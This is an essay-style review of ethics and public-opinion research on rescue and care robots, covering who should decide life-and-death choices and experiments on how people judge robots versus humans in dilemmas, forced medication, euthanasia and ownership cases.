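One argument for leaving the choice to people is that machines do not understand what is at stake. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes this argument from virtue ethics, which judges people by their character and reasons as well as their behaviour. A machine might do exactly what a good person would do, but it would be following patterns rather than acting for the right reasons. A functionalist would answer that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. *Moral zombies* responds that we may never build a machine whose behaviour fully matches ours. I suspect the robot's reasons matter much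 less to someone trapped in Room B than where it goes.

 

Accountability is a better reason to leave the choice to people. A fire commander who chose Room A can explain the decision to the family of the person in Room B and can lose the job over it, while the robot can do neither. But keeping a person nominally in charge is not enough. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, points out that a supervisor needs real power to intervene and enough information to know when to. Without these, the operator closest to the machine takes the blame for failures that other people caused. An operator with two seconds to approve the robot's choice of room is in that position.

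### What people think of machines that decide

Members of the public also tend to want people to make these decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In each of the first four, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a life-and-death or otherwise serious decision. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make the decision.

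| Decision | Human decider | Machine decider |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and missile stories, the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result, so the gap cannot come from readers assuming the machine would choose differently. Bigman and Gray also repeated the missile study without describing the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", a phrase from the original stories that might have biased readers against it. The gap was nearly as large, at 2.77 against 1.65. In two further studies, people preferred that a human decide even when the outcome was good.

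Participants also rated how well each decider could think and feel. They gave machines lower scores on both, especially on feeling, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. That does not prove that the lack of feeling causes the aversion. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, the aversion did not shrink. Making it seem more expert reduced the aversion, but only when its advantage over humans was very obvious. Participants also found the machine more acceptable when it only gave advice and a human made the final decision.

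In a later University of Kent study, people preferred human moral advisers to artificial ones even when both gave the same advice, according to Shryock in *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds*.

These results support leaving the choice to people when people are available to make it. In the surgery story, the child's parents could not be reached, but a doctor could have decided instead of the computer. None of the four stories in the table describes a case where only the machine could act. Someone who rates a computer at 1.91 when a doctor could decide might rate it much higher if otherwise nobody would go into either room. Other experiments address how people judge particular rescue decisions by robots.

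### When the robot is out of contact

If smoke and concrete cut the robot's radio link just as it reaches the corridor, it cannot leave the choice to anyone else, because anything it does will affect who lives. Everyone in both rooms may die if it waits for instructions, and the people in the farther room may die if it goes to the nearer one. Winfield's 14 failed runs show what can happen when designers provide no rule for this situation.

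This is a good objection to requiring a person to choose at that moment, but the robot still doesn't have to make its own moral judgment, because the fire service can set the priorities before sending it in. Longo describes a division of labour in which drones search, map and detect hazards by themselves, while people keep authority over rescue priorities and how much risk responders should take. Taurek's captain is in a similar position. His duty comes from a policy that the islanders could have agreed to in advance, and he would have the same duty if his radio failed.

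A rule set in advance still leaves much of the decision to the robot. If the commander tells it to maximise expected survivors, it has to estimate each person's chances of survival, and those estimates determine which room it chooses. Longo cites a test in which drones measured people's heart rates from the air. The average error was about 14 beats a minute, and the method failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected it. In the worked example, an error of six percentage points in the estimates for Room A was enough to change the decision. Another system Longo describes has a special category for casualties who may be dead, because its designers thought it wrong to declare someone dead remotely.

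The commander could choose a rule that requires less interpretation by the robot. To count people, the robot only has to detect them, and to go to the nearest room, it needs little more than a map. But a simpler rule may save fewer lives. In the example, counting people sends the robot to Room A, where the expected number of survivors is 0.8 instead of 0.9. The fire service may therefore have to accept fewer expected survivors to leave more of the decision to people, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it trusts the robot's estimates.

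Another option, based on Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to restrict where people use a machine, is to keep the robot out of places where it might lose contact. That is reasonable if firefighters can go in instead. If they can't, the people in both rooms get no help, and they would presumably prefer a robot with an imperfect rule.

The care case is easier because the robot usually has time. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, which describes a robot for assessing casualties, says that such machines should "aid, not replace, human experts", and a home robot can often follow that advice by waiting. If the father refuses the sedative, the robot can put the pill down and phone a nurse, and the likely result is a bad night's sleep. If the daughter orders it to push the neighbour away, it can keep its arms still while it asks for help. But someone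 has to decide in advance whom it should call, because if it can call only the daughter, leaving the choice to people means obeying the owner.

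## Whom people expect a rescue robot to save

A fire service that sets its robot's priorities in advance may want a rule that the public would accept, and an obvious choice is to save the most lives. The first experiments to compare how people morally judge humans and robots suggested that people want robots to follow this rule even more than they want humans to. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) gave 316 people the mine dilemma, in which a repairman or a robot can divert a runaway train so that it kills one miner instead of four. They asked participants about permissibility, wrongness and blame.

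In the first of their two experiments, 73.5% of participants would have permitted the robot to divert the train, and 65.4% would have permitted the repairman to. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) later reanalysed those answers, which came from only 127 people, and found that chance could easily explain the difference.

The other two results looked stronger. According to a summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), far fewer people thought the robot was wrong to sacrifice the one miner than thought the same of the repairman. People also blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but they blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for diverting it.

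### What held up in later experiments

The wrongness result has replicated least well. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz reported three more experiments, with drawings beside the story, and found no human-robot asymmetry in wrongness in any of them. In the third, 24% of participants thought it wrong for a mechanical-looking robot to let the four miners die, and 18% thought it wrong for the robot to sacrifice one person to save them. For the repairman the figures were 20% and 25%, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

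What people permit a robot to do seems to depend on their country. In two experiments, Komatsu and colleagues found that Japanese participants were about ten percentage points more willing to let a robot sacrifice the one miner than to let a human do it. Americans, who took part only in the second experiment, were about equally willing in both cases, with 55% permitting the robot to do it and 57% the human.

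The asymmetry has appeared most consistently in judgments of blame, though not in every experiment. The table shows average blame in the four experiments that found at least some sign of it. "Acts" means the agent sacrifices one miner to save four. In two of the experiments, the agent does this by opening a chute instead of turning a switch. This drops a heavy cart onto the track, which slows the train, but a miner falls with the cart and dies.

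| Experiment | Robot acts | Robot refrains | Human acts | Human refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment (switch, mechanical-looking robot) | 24.0 | 31.4 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment (chute, mechanical-looking robot) | 33.6 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first experiment (switch, Japan) | 36.3 | 30.4 | 38.3 | 22.0 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second experiment (chute, Japan and US) | 42.4 | 23.7 | 41.2 | 14.3 |

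In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for refraining, by roughly 4 to 9 points. The results for acting are less consistent: people in the 2016 experiments blamed the robot much less than the human, while people in the 2021 experiments blamed the two about equally. Part of this change may come from whose answers the researchers counted. In the first 2016 experiment, about a third of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and many of them set the blame slider to zero, which lowered the robot's averages, whereas Komatsu and colleagues excluded such people.

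Researchers often express a gap like this as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average asymmetry of 0.25 across earlier studies with more than 3,000 Americans, in which people judged humans and robots differently only when the agent refrained. In their second experiment, the extra blame for a robot that refrained was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, though the American result was not statistically significant by itself.

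An effect of this size can easily fail to appear. It did not appear in the largest of the 2016 experiments, which had 941 participants. In the first experiment, it disappeared when the story said that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. In 2026, Chen and Xie found no significant difference between a repairman and a robot.

The evidence now supports only a modest tendency to blame a robot more than a human for standing by. This is weaker than wanting robots to save the most lives. In both 2021 experiments, people blamed the robot more for saving the four than for letting them die, so a designer who cared only about avoiding blame would build a robot that left the train alone. The tendency is stronger among people who had already said that the sacrifice was permissible. When they learned that the agent had refrained, they gave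 the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human.

### Saving more lives or doing something

In all the mine experiments, the agent can save four people only by acting and can obey the rule against killing only by doing nothing. This is a flaw because readers who blame the robot for leaving the switch alone could have different reasons. They may think that robots should save as many lives as possible, or they may care little about the numbers but think that a machine stationed at a switch should act when a train is about to crash, whereas a human might understandably freeze.

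Researchers have taken the second possibility seriously. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine and justify a human's decision than a robot's. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, add that a robot that does nothing in a dilemma may make people wonder why anyone gave it the job. Either explanation would lead to extra blame for a robot that stands by, but so would a belief that robots should save the most lives, so repeating the mine experiment with more people can't distinguish between these explanations.

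A story avoids the problem if every option in it is an action. In the fire with two rooms, for example, the robot has to go to one room or the other. A rescue at sea is another such story.

### The fisherman and the drunken boaters

Sundvall and colleagues wrote a story in which two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water, and the boaters and the fisherman drift apart. A lifeguard, either a human or a robot, sees the crash but has time to reach only the fisherman or the two boaters. Saving the boaters saves more lives, but they caused the accident. The team ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey that about 19,000 people answered.

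In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers each read one version and rated their moral approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. When the lifeguard was a robot, people rated saving the fisherman 1.01 points higher than saving the boaters (*d* = 0.60). When the lifeguard was human, the difference was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. So people approved more of a robot that saved one person than of one that saved two, the opposite of what the mine experiments suggest.

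The preference seemed to come from the boaters' guilt, and a later experiment isolated the effect of guilt by putting only one person in the motorboat. People strongly preferred saving the fisherman, whoever the lifeguard was. They approved of saving him slightly more, by 0.43 points, when the drunk boater seemed to be upper-class. With one life on each side, judgments of human and robot lifeguards did not reliably differ.

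The web survey, which the team ran with the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, asked only about a robot. When the boaters were drunk, respondents rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman at 6.32 out of 7 on average, and of saving the boaters at 2.94 (*d* = 1.89). They then rated a version in which a motor fault had caused the crash, and the averages were 4.93 for saving the fisherman and 5.10 for saving the two boaters (*d* = 0.09).

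That is only weak evidence of public support for Taurek's view that a rescuer need not save the larger group, because the survey asked how acceptable each rescue was. Someone who prefers saving two people can still find it acceptable to save one. Everyone also saw the drunken version first, which may have drawn attention away from how many people each rescue would save.

The last three experiments had better controls. In two of them, either the fisherman or the boaters were drunk. The first of these had 912 English-speaking participants, mostly in Britain, and the second had 811 Czech volunteers. In the third experiment, with 915 English speakers, the fisherman and boaters were either all drunk or all sober. All the participants rated both possible rescues, and the robot was always a humanlike android.

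When only one party was drunk, people found saving the drunk party much less acceptable, by 2.32 points in the English-speaking sample and 1.63 in the Czech one. When everyone was equally guilty or equally innocent, the original preference reversed, and people thought it better to save the two boaters than the one fisherman. Both patterns held for human and robot lifeguards. The robot differed in how harshly people judged the choices they disliked:

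| Who was drunk | Whom the lifeguard saved | How much less acceptable the choice was for a robot than for a human |
|---|---|---|
| The fisherman | The fisherman | 0.69 points (English speakers), 0.76 (Czechs) |
| The boaters | The two boaters | 0.06 (English speakers, not significant), 0.40 (Czechs) |
| Everyone or nobody | The fisherman | 0.49 |
| Everyone or nobody | The two boaters | 0.05 (not significant) |

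People judged the robot most harshly, relative to the human, when it saved a drunk fisherman and left two sober people to drown. This choice saved fewer people and favored the one at fault. Even then, the difference between the robot's and the human's ratings was small (*d* of about 0.25).

Sundvall and colleagues then pooled their experiments, using a measure almost identical to *d*. Across all decisions, people rated robots 0.17 lower than humans. The gap was 0.29 when the lifeguard saved the guilty party and not statistically significant when the lifeguard saved the innocent one. The gap was also larger for saving one person (0.24) than for saving two (0.12).

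These gaps are small compared with the effects of guilt and numbers. Saving the guilty party instead of the innocent one lowered ratings by 1.46 for robots and 1.15 for humans, a difference that was significant in the main analysis but not in an alternative one. Saving two people instead of one raised ratings by 0.93 for robots and 0.78 for humans, which is not a significant difference. In the boat experiments, people wanted human and robot lifeguards to make the same choices but were somewhat less forgiving when the robot chose badly. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), by contrast, reported an "agent-type value fork", meaning that people hold humans and AI to different moral standards.

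It is less clear why guilt matters so much. People may want to protect the innocent or to punish the guilty. Sundvall and colleagues lean towards protection because, when everyone was drunk, people still preferred to save two boaters over one fisherman, even though saving the fisherman would have punished more people. This is a weak test, because someone could want drunk boaters to be rescued last without wanting more of them to die.

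The preference for the innocent conflicts with the principle that everyone has an equal claim on a public rescuer. It would also be hard to build into a machine. The lifeguard in the story saw the crash, but a robot entering a burning building would rarely know who caused the fire. If it guessed wrong, it would abandon an innocent person for a reason that medics do not consider in triage.

The experiments also can't show how many lives it would take to outweigh guilt, because they only tested choices between saving two people and saving one. People might well want the lifeguard to save five drunk boaters before one sober fisherman.

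### Why people judge a robot's bad choices more harshly

Sundvall and colleagues offer several explanations for the harsher judgments but acknowledge that they are speculating. People may expect a robot to be more rational than a human and free of the emotions that make life-or-death decisions hard. They may also find it easier to sympathise with a human lifeguard, who risks drowning too. People usually justify using robots by saying that they will make fewer mistakes, so a robot that chooses badly undermines the reason for using it. Each explanation would account for why robots lose approval mainly for choices that people dislike, but the experiments didn't test any of them.

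Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, did test a related idea, that people judge machines more by results and humans more by intentions. Their analysis used answers from 625 people in Britain, who read nine short stories about someone called Alice. Some participants learned that Alice was human and others that Alice was a machine. In one story she digs up a grave without noticing it, and in another she makes a mistake while directing traffic and two vehicles collide. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was, and the researchers fitted this equation:

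wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

They also included a constant, which does not affect the comparison. For machines, *a* was 0.334 and *c* was 0.158, and for humans they were 0.204 and 0.226. When people saw no intention, harm therefore had a weight of 0.334 in judgments of a machine and 0.204 in judgments of a human. When they saw an act as fully intentional, the weights were much closer, at 0.492 and 0.430. The difference is therefore greatest for accidents, which people forgive more readily in a human than in a machine.

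Describing the machine as better able to plan and act brought judgments closer to those of humans, but describing it as able to feel did not.

However, people can judge a machine by its results without wanting it to save the largest number. In the first boat experiment, they cared about who survived as well as how many. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) reports that the wider evidence is mixed on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In some studies people judged AI less harshly, and in others they blamed it as much or more.

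### Robots that look human or unsettling

In their 2016 mine experiments, Malle and Scheutz used drawings to control which kind of robot readers pictured. They showed people a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer, and described the two robots identically. In the first experiment, people blamed the mechanical-looking robot 7.4 points more for refraining than for acting. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for refraining than for acting, and their judgments of the man were similar.

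Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people treat a robot more like a human if it looks like one. But when they compared the two robots directly, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). It is also odd that people judged the stationary computer, which looks nothing like a human, much as they judged the man.

The boat experiments point the other way. In one, Sundvall and colleagues compared a human lifeguard with a floating drone that only followed its programming and an android that could think for itself. People judged the android more harshly than the other two for saving the drunk boaters. In the next experiment, the researchers swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think for itself and the android could not. This time people judged both robots, but not the human, more harshly for saving the boaters than for saving the fisherman. Looking human and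 thinking independently may each raise the standards people apply to a robot, and neither made people treat the robot like a human lifeguard.

Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, studied robots that unsettle people. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that a robot becomes creepy when it looks almost human. In the first of two experiments, 624 people saw a photograph of a human or of one of four real robots and rated the decisions that human or robot made in a set of dilemmas. Most of the dilemmas were harsher than the mine dilemma, including the bridge version of the trolley dilemma.

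When the agent sacrificed one person to save more, people rated the two creepiest robots about a third of a point lower than the human on a seven-point scale, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When the agent refused to make the sacrifice, people rated those robots higher than the human. Creepiness can't be the whole explanation, because the robot that drove the effect looked mechanical, while the creepiest of the four robots was the most humanlike.

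The second experiment used computer-generated faces that blended a human with a robot, and appearance had no effect. Laakasuo thinks the images were not realistic enough to unsettle anyone. That may be right, but the experiment had only 221 participants in eight groups, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the first experiment.

Laakasuo's first experiment also conflicts with the 2016 finding that people judged a mechanical-looking robot less harshly for sacrificing the one miner. Laakasuo attributes the conflict mainly to the dilemmas, since pushing a man to his death involves the agent more directly than turning a switch. The studies also differ in whether they used photographs or drawings, and in whether they asked about the morality of the decision or the blame the agent deserves. With so many differences, it is still unclear whether a friendlier face would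 make a robot's rescue decisions more acceptable. Laakasuo asks for other groups to repeat the work.

### Age, survival odds and the robot's owner

In the film *I, Robot*, a robot finds Detective Spooner and a 12-year-old child trapped in sinking cars. It saves Spooner because the child is less likely to survive, and Spooner distrusts robots afterwards. The choice is between one life and another, and neither person is to blame, so the number of lives and blame, which mattered most in the boat experiments, do not settle it. A robot following a rule of maximising expected survivors would save Spooner. Spooner's anger suggests another rule, that a rescuer should try to save a child even when the child is less likely to survive.

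Sundvall and colleagues open their paper with this scene, but their experiments do not vary age or the chances of survival. Komatsu and colleagues describe a robot at a damaged nuclear plant that must choose between a badly injured worker far away and a less injured one nearby, but only to explain why the question matters.

In one of the stories from Zhang and colleagues, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and Alice can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. Both plans save 5,000 people on average, so maximising expected survivors does not favour either. Alice tries to save everyone and fails. Because all the participants read about the same gamble and failure, their answers show how people react to a bad outcome, not which plan they would have wanted.

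Research on driverless cars bears more closely on whether a robot should favour its owner. Scheutz and Malle ask whether a car should put its own driver's safety first. Sundvall and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide study by Awad and colleagues (2018), in which people preferred cars to save the most lives even at the expense of the passengers. People in that study also tended to favour the young.

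A car's passengers are often its owners, so these answers count against a robot that always puts its owner first. But they may not apply to a rescue robot. A car that protects its passengers may kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have been safe, whereas a robot that goes to its owner's room fails to help someone who was already in danger. People might forgive that failure more easily, as they would forgive Taurek's private boat owner.

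None of the rescue experiments described here tested whether people expect a robot to favor its owner, because none put the owner among the people in danger. The boat story could test this if some readers were told that the robot belongs to the coastguard, and others that it belongs to the fisherman, who bought it in case he ever fell in. If everyone were sober, the coastguard's robot should presumably save the two boaters. The experiment would show whether people expect the same of the fisherman's robot.

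## Whose wishes people expect a care robot to follow

Unlike the robots in the rescue experiments, which get no orders, a care robot may get conflicting orders from a patient, a doctor, a relative and whoever bought it. The person it might harm is often the one it looks after. According to the argument for loyalty, the robot should normally follow that person's own wishes. Researchers have tested whether the public agrees, mostly with stories about a patient who refuses medicine, like the father whose daughter wants him to take a sedative.

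### A doctor's order to use force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews at nine care homes in three Finnish cities. An anthropologist read 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear to the patient's loss of control, and many became so absorbed in it that they forgot the nurse was a robot. The residents who needed the most care were slightly less upset, and thought they would probably get used to anything.

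When the anthropologist asked how they would feel about a human nurse doing the same, the residents disagreed. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Many others said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons, and that the nurse could check with the doctor what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman worried that with a robot she would not know "if the doctor has actually ordered it". Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who should ultimately be responsible but were adamant that it should not be the robot, which is close to Bryson's view.

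The residents heard only the version in which the robot uses force, so the interviews can't show how they would have judged a robot that let the patient refuse. Four experiments compared the two responses. In their story, set in 2035, a patient in compulsory treatment refuses medicine, and the chief physician says that the patient must take it. The nurse is either a woman or a robot. The woman knows from experience that the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and the robot has the same information in its database. The nurse then either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the doctor.

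Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, such as that it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. Laakasuo and colleagues averaged the ratings into an approval score from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a public library, people approved more of nurses who respected the refusal than of those who used force. They rated the robot nurse 0.97 points lower than the human nurse for using force, but rated the two equally for respecting the refusal.

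A robot therefore lost approval by doing what the doctor told it to. It could stand by without any penalty, whereas in the mine experiments people tended to blame a robot more than a human for standing by.

The other three experiments each changed one more detail, to see whether the gap would close.

| What the story varied | Participants | Version | How much lower people rated the robot than the human for using force |
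|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 135 | Basic story | 0.97 |
| The nurse's competence | 981 | Colleagues praise the nurse | 0.58 |
| | | The nurse keeps making mistakes | 0.68 |
| What happened next | 267 | The patient's health stays the same | 0.56 |
| | | The patient dies the next day | 0.70 |
| Who gave the order | 500 | A human or an AI doctor | About 0.72 |

The last figure is an estimate. Laakasuo and colleagues report a gap of 1.44, but the test statistic beside it fits a gap half that size, so the published number is probably the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor. The four samples add up to 1,883 people, although the paper gives a total of 2,150.

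Competence mattered mainly for the human nurse. When Lena kept making mistakes, people rated her 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor and using force than for disobeying. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people do not trust a poor nurse's judgment and would rather she deferred to a senior colleague. People did not, however, prefer an unreliable robot to obey. A supplementary experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, found the same difference when the story described the nurse as unpopular instead of incompetent.

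The patient's death lowered approval of every nurse, even though the cause in the story was a sudden illness with no stated link to the medicine. Neither the death nor replacing the chief physician with an AI closed the gap. A robot following an AI's order was judged no more harshly than one following a human's, which suggests that people did not simply dislike having machines in charge. People were more willing to see a nurse ignore an AI doctor than a human one, and most willing when the nurse was a robot.

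Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles such as autonomy. Another reading is that people don't want machines to use force on a patient's body, whoever asks for it. If so, a manufacturer could satisfy them by building a robot that is unable to hold anyone down, which would not need to judge the doctor's order.

The story also makes disobedience easy to approve of, because the medicine is not essential. People might judge the robot differently if the patient would die without it. Each participant saw only one ending, and the researchers warn that people might answer differently if they had to choose between an obedient robot and a disobedient one.

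### Insisting without force

A milder version of the story helps to separate the use of force from disregard for a refusal. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) moved the story to a patient's home and collected answers from 524 people, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese. The patient, Mrs M., has a physical illness and a clear mind, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, again either a nurse or a nursing robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then says either that she respects the decision or that she does not accept it and Mrs M. will have to take the medicine. The story ends there, without anyone touching the patient.

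People again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, by 5.16 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale of moral acceptance. This time, whether the nurse was a robot made no detectable difference. The robot scored 5.07 when it respected the refusal and 4.54 when it insisted.

The other ratings complicate the preference:

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
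| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found it more acceptable to let Mrs M. refuse, but they rated a nurse who did not let her refuse as slightly more competent and trustworthy. The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena had explained the benefits of the medicine, not when she had warned about the harm of missing it. These differences are small compared with the one in warmth, but a designer could not make a robot score highest on both kindness and competence.

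Participants also held the human nurse more morally responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), regardless of the decision. Like the care-home residents, they seem to have thought that someone else is largely responsible for what a robot does.

The use of force may not explain the gap between humans and robots in the Finnish story, because Soares and colleagues also changed the country, the setting, the patient's mental state and some of the rating questions, and any of these could matter. They recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances, and excluded 317 of the 841 people who started, mainly for skipping too many questions. Two-thirds of those who remained were women, and few had ever needed care at home.

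### Patients who cannot say what they want

An unconscious patient has no present wish for a robot to respect. Many of the same researchers studied this situation in eight experiments with about 5,800 people, reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025). In their story, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor judges that he will probably never wake up, and then either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

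Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning it off was 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale for the robot than for the human, and among 301 Czech speakers it was 0.52 points lower. When the doctor kept Andy alive, neither group judged the robot and the human differently.

Both groups approved more of turning off Andy's life support than of keeping it on, so the robot lost approval for making the more popular choice. In the boat and nursing experiments, by contrast, robots lost approval mainly for choices that people disliked.

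In three experiments, one doctor recommended turning off life support and another made the decision, and either doctor could be a human or a machine. People approved most when both were human and least when both were machines. Approval fell in between when a human decided on an AI's advice, so hospitals that plan to use AI only as an adviser in such cases may still meet some resistance.

Laakasuo and colleagues then tested a case in which the patient says what he wants. An elderly person with a terminal illness feels as if he is suffocating and repeatedly asks the doctor, who is either a human or a robot, to end his suffering. Depending on the version, the doctor never starts treatment, switches off the respirator, gives painkillers that turn out to be fatal, or gives deep sedation meant to kill. The 830 participants approved less of the robot than of the human in every version except switching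 off the respirator, where the gap was 0.29 and could have been due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the gap between people's acceptance of a robot and of a human disappeared both for a lethal injection and for removing the respirator at the patient's request. The results support this only weakly for the respirator and not for the injection. The gap was smaller in the respirator ending than in the others, but the main test did not show that it depended on the ending. So it is still uncertain whether a clear request from the patient makes people accept a robot as readily as a human.

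Two more experiments examined the quality of the machine's judgment. When colleagues praised the doctor's work, people approved equally of a robot and a human who turned off the life support. But their approval of the two differed by 0.47 when the doctor kept it on, a gap that the earlier experiments gave no reason to expect. In the last experiment, which had no human doctor for comparison, people approved slightly more of an AI that could explain its method (by 0.21 points) and of one with a better record. They approved equally of an AI that could not explain itself if its past predictions were about 12 percentage points more accurate.

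People may object to a machine doing something serious to a person's body without that person's agreement. This fits most of the medical stories, since it would explain why people objected to forced medicine and to turning off Andy's life support, and why they did not mind a robot that merely told Mrs M. to take her pill. But people also rated the robot lower for never starting treatment on a dying patient who wanted to die, even though it did nothing to his body and had his agreement. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a rule that predicts all these results.

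### Who owns the robot

These stories don't specify who bought the robot, but a readers' poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, a robotics ethics think tank, varied the owner. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can no longer fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke, asks for junk food against his doctor's advice.

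In more than three-quarters of the 325 responses reported in the Open Roboethics Institute's *Results*, people thought the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it. That fell to fewer than half if someone else owned it. Answers shifted mostly between "always" and "never". Almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it thought it should never obey a patient who did not.

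But when the poll asked directly whether the robot's obedience should depend on who owned it, people split evenly. Some must have let ownership change their answers about Emma and Jack and then denied that it should matter. They may have been thinking less about property than about what each owner wanted the robot for. A hospital that sends a robot home with Emma presumably wants it to improve her health, whereas if Emma bought the robot herself, she may have wanted it to fetch things.

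Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) was a poll open to anyone reading the robotics website, so its percentages describe robot enthusiasts who chose to respond. Each respondent also considered both kinds of owner, which may have suggested that the owner ought to matter. The poll is better evidence that ownership can affect people's judgments than of how many people it affects.

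The poll also does not show that people want a robot to obey its owner against the patient's wishes. In both cases the patient gives the order and a doctor objects. Owning the robot gave Emma more authority over her own drinking. If her daughter owned it, people might still think the daughter had no right to make it force Emma to drink wine. The poll grouped relatives, doctors and hospitals together as "someone else", although a doctor has professional duties to Emma that a daughter does not.

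In their comments, respondents disagreed about what the robot should do. One wrote, "People should be able to do whatever they want with their property." Others wanted the robot to do whatever was best for the patient's health. Some wanted a compromise, such as a robot that would refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then bring the drink. Another suggested that the patient and doctor should program the robot together.

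### What older people and their carers say

Few of the people in these polls and experiments were likely to live with a care robot soon. ACCOMPANY, the European project for which Sorell and Draper proposed their six values, asked people who might. It held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with 55 older people, 30 relatives or friends who cared for someone, and 38 professional carers. They discussed four invented people who had a robot at home:

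- **Marie**, 78, has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she moves about. She ignores the robot's prompts to walk and misleads her nurse about how much she moves.
- **Frank**, 89, is lonely. His daughter wants the robot to interest him in an online fishing forum, and he isn't keen.
- **Nina**, 70, is rude to her daughter and carers, so someone has programmed the robot not to cooperate until she is polite.
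- **Louis**, 75, plays poker online and does not let the robot tell his family when he falls. They want to reprogram it to report his falls and block the poker.

In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report that the older participants generally thought a householder of sound mind should decide how to live, even if other people disagreed or were somewhat inconvenienced. When a Dutch group discussed whether Frank's daughter could program his robot, one member said no, because the family should respect Frank's opinion.

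Many participants nevertheless accepted considerable pressure on Frank. A British participant thought that the daughter could add the forum and leave him to discover it. A French participant suggested pretending to have pressed the wrong button, so that Frank would see the forum by accident. They objected much less to a robot that nudged or even tricked him than to one that left him no choice. In the case of the sedative, this would allow the daughter to have the robot offer the pill again an hour later, but not hide it in his soup, because he would then have no chance to refuse.

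The groups differed most over whether the robot should encourage Nina to be polite. The Dutch participants tended to value politeness, even towards a machine, and were readier to let the robot encourage it. More people in the other groups resented the idea. One British participant said that having to say "please" to a machine before it brought a cup of tea would be infantilising. Reminders to take medicine were popular in every group.

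Safety was the main exception to the householder's authority. Participants sympathised with Louis's wish to get up by himself after a fall, but were uncomfortable with letting him tell the robot never to call for help, even when he could not get up. They were less sure about his poker playing. Many said the money was his to enjoy, while others would limit his gambling if he might be unable to pay his bills.

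Some also thought that Marie had given up part of her freedom to refuse when she accepted a robot meant to help her recover. Draper and colleagues partly agree. They say nobody should force her to walk, but the provider could reasonably take the robot back if she would not cooperate, as long as she had understood and agreed to its purpose beforehand. They compare this to accepting a car on condition that you give your neighbours lifts. The argument works for Marie and a health service, but it supports the daughter less. A father who agreed to a robot that cooks and cleans has not agreed to take sedatives, so threatening to send the robot back if he refuses them would be closer to coercion.

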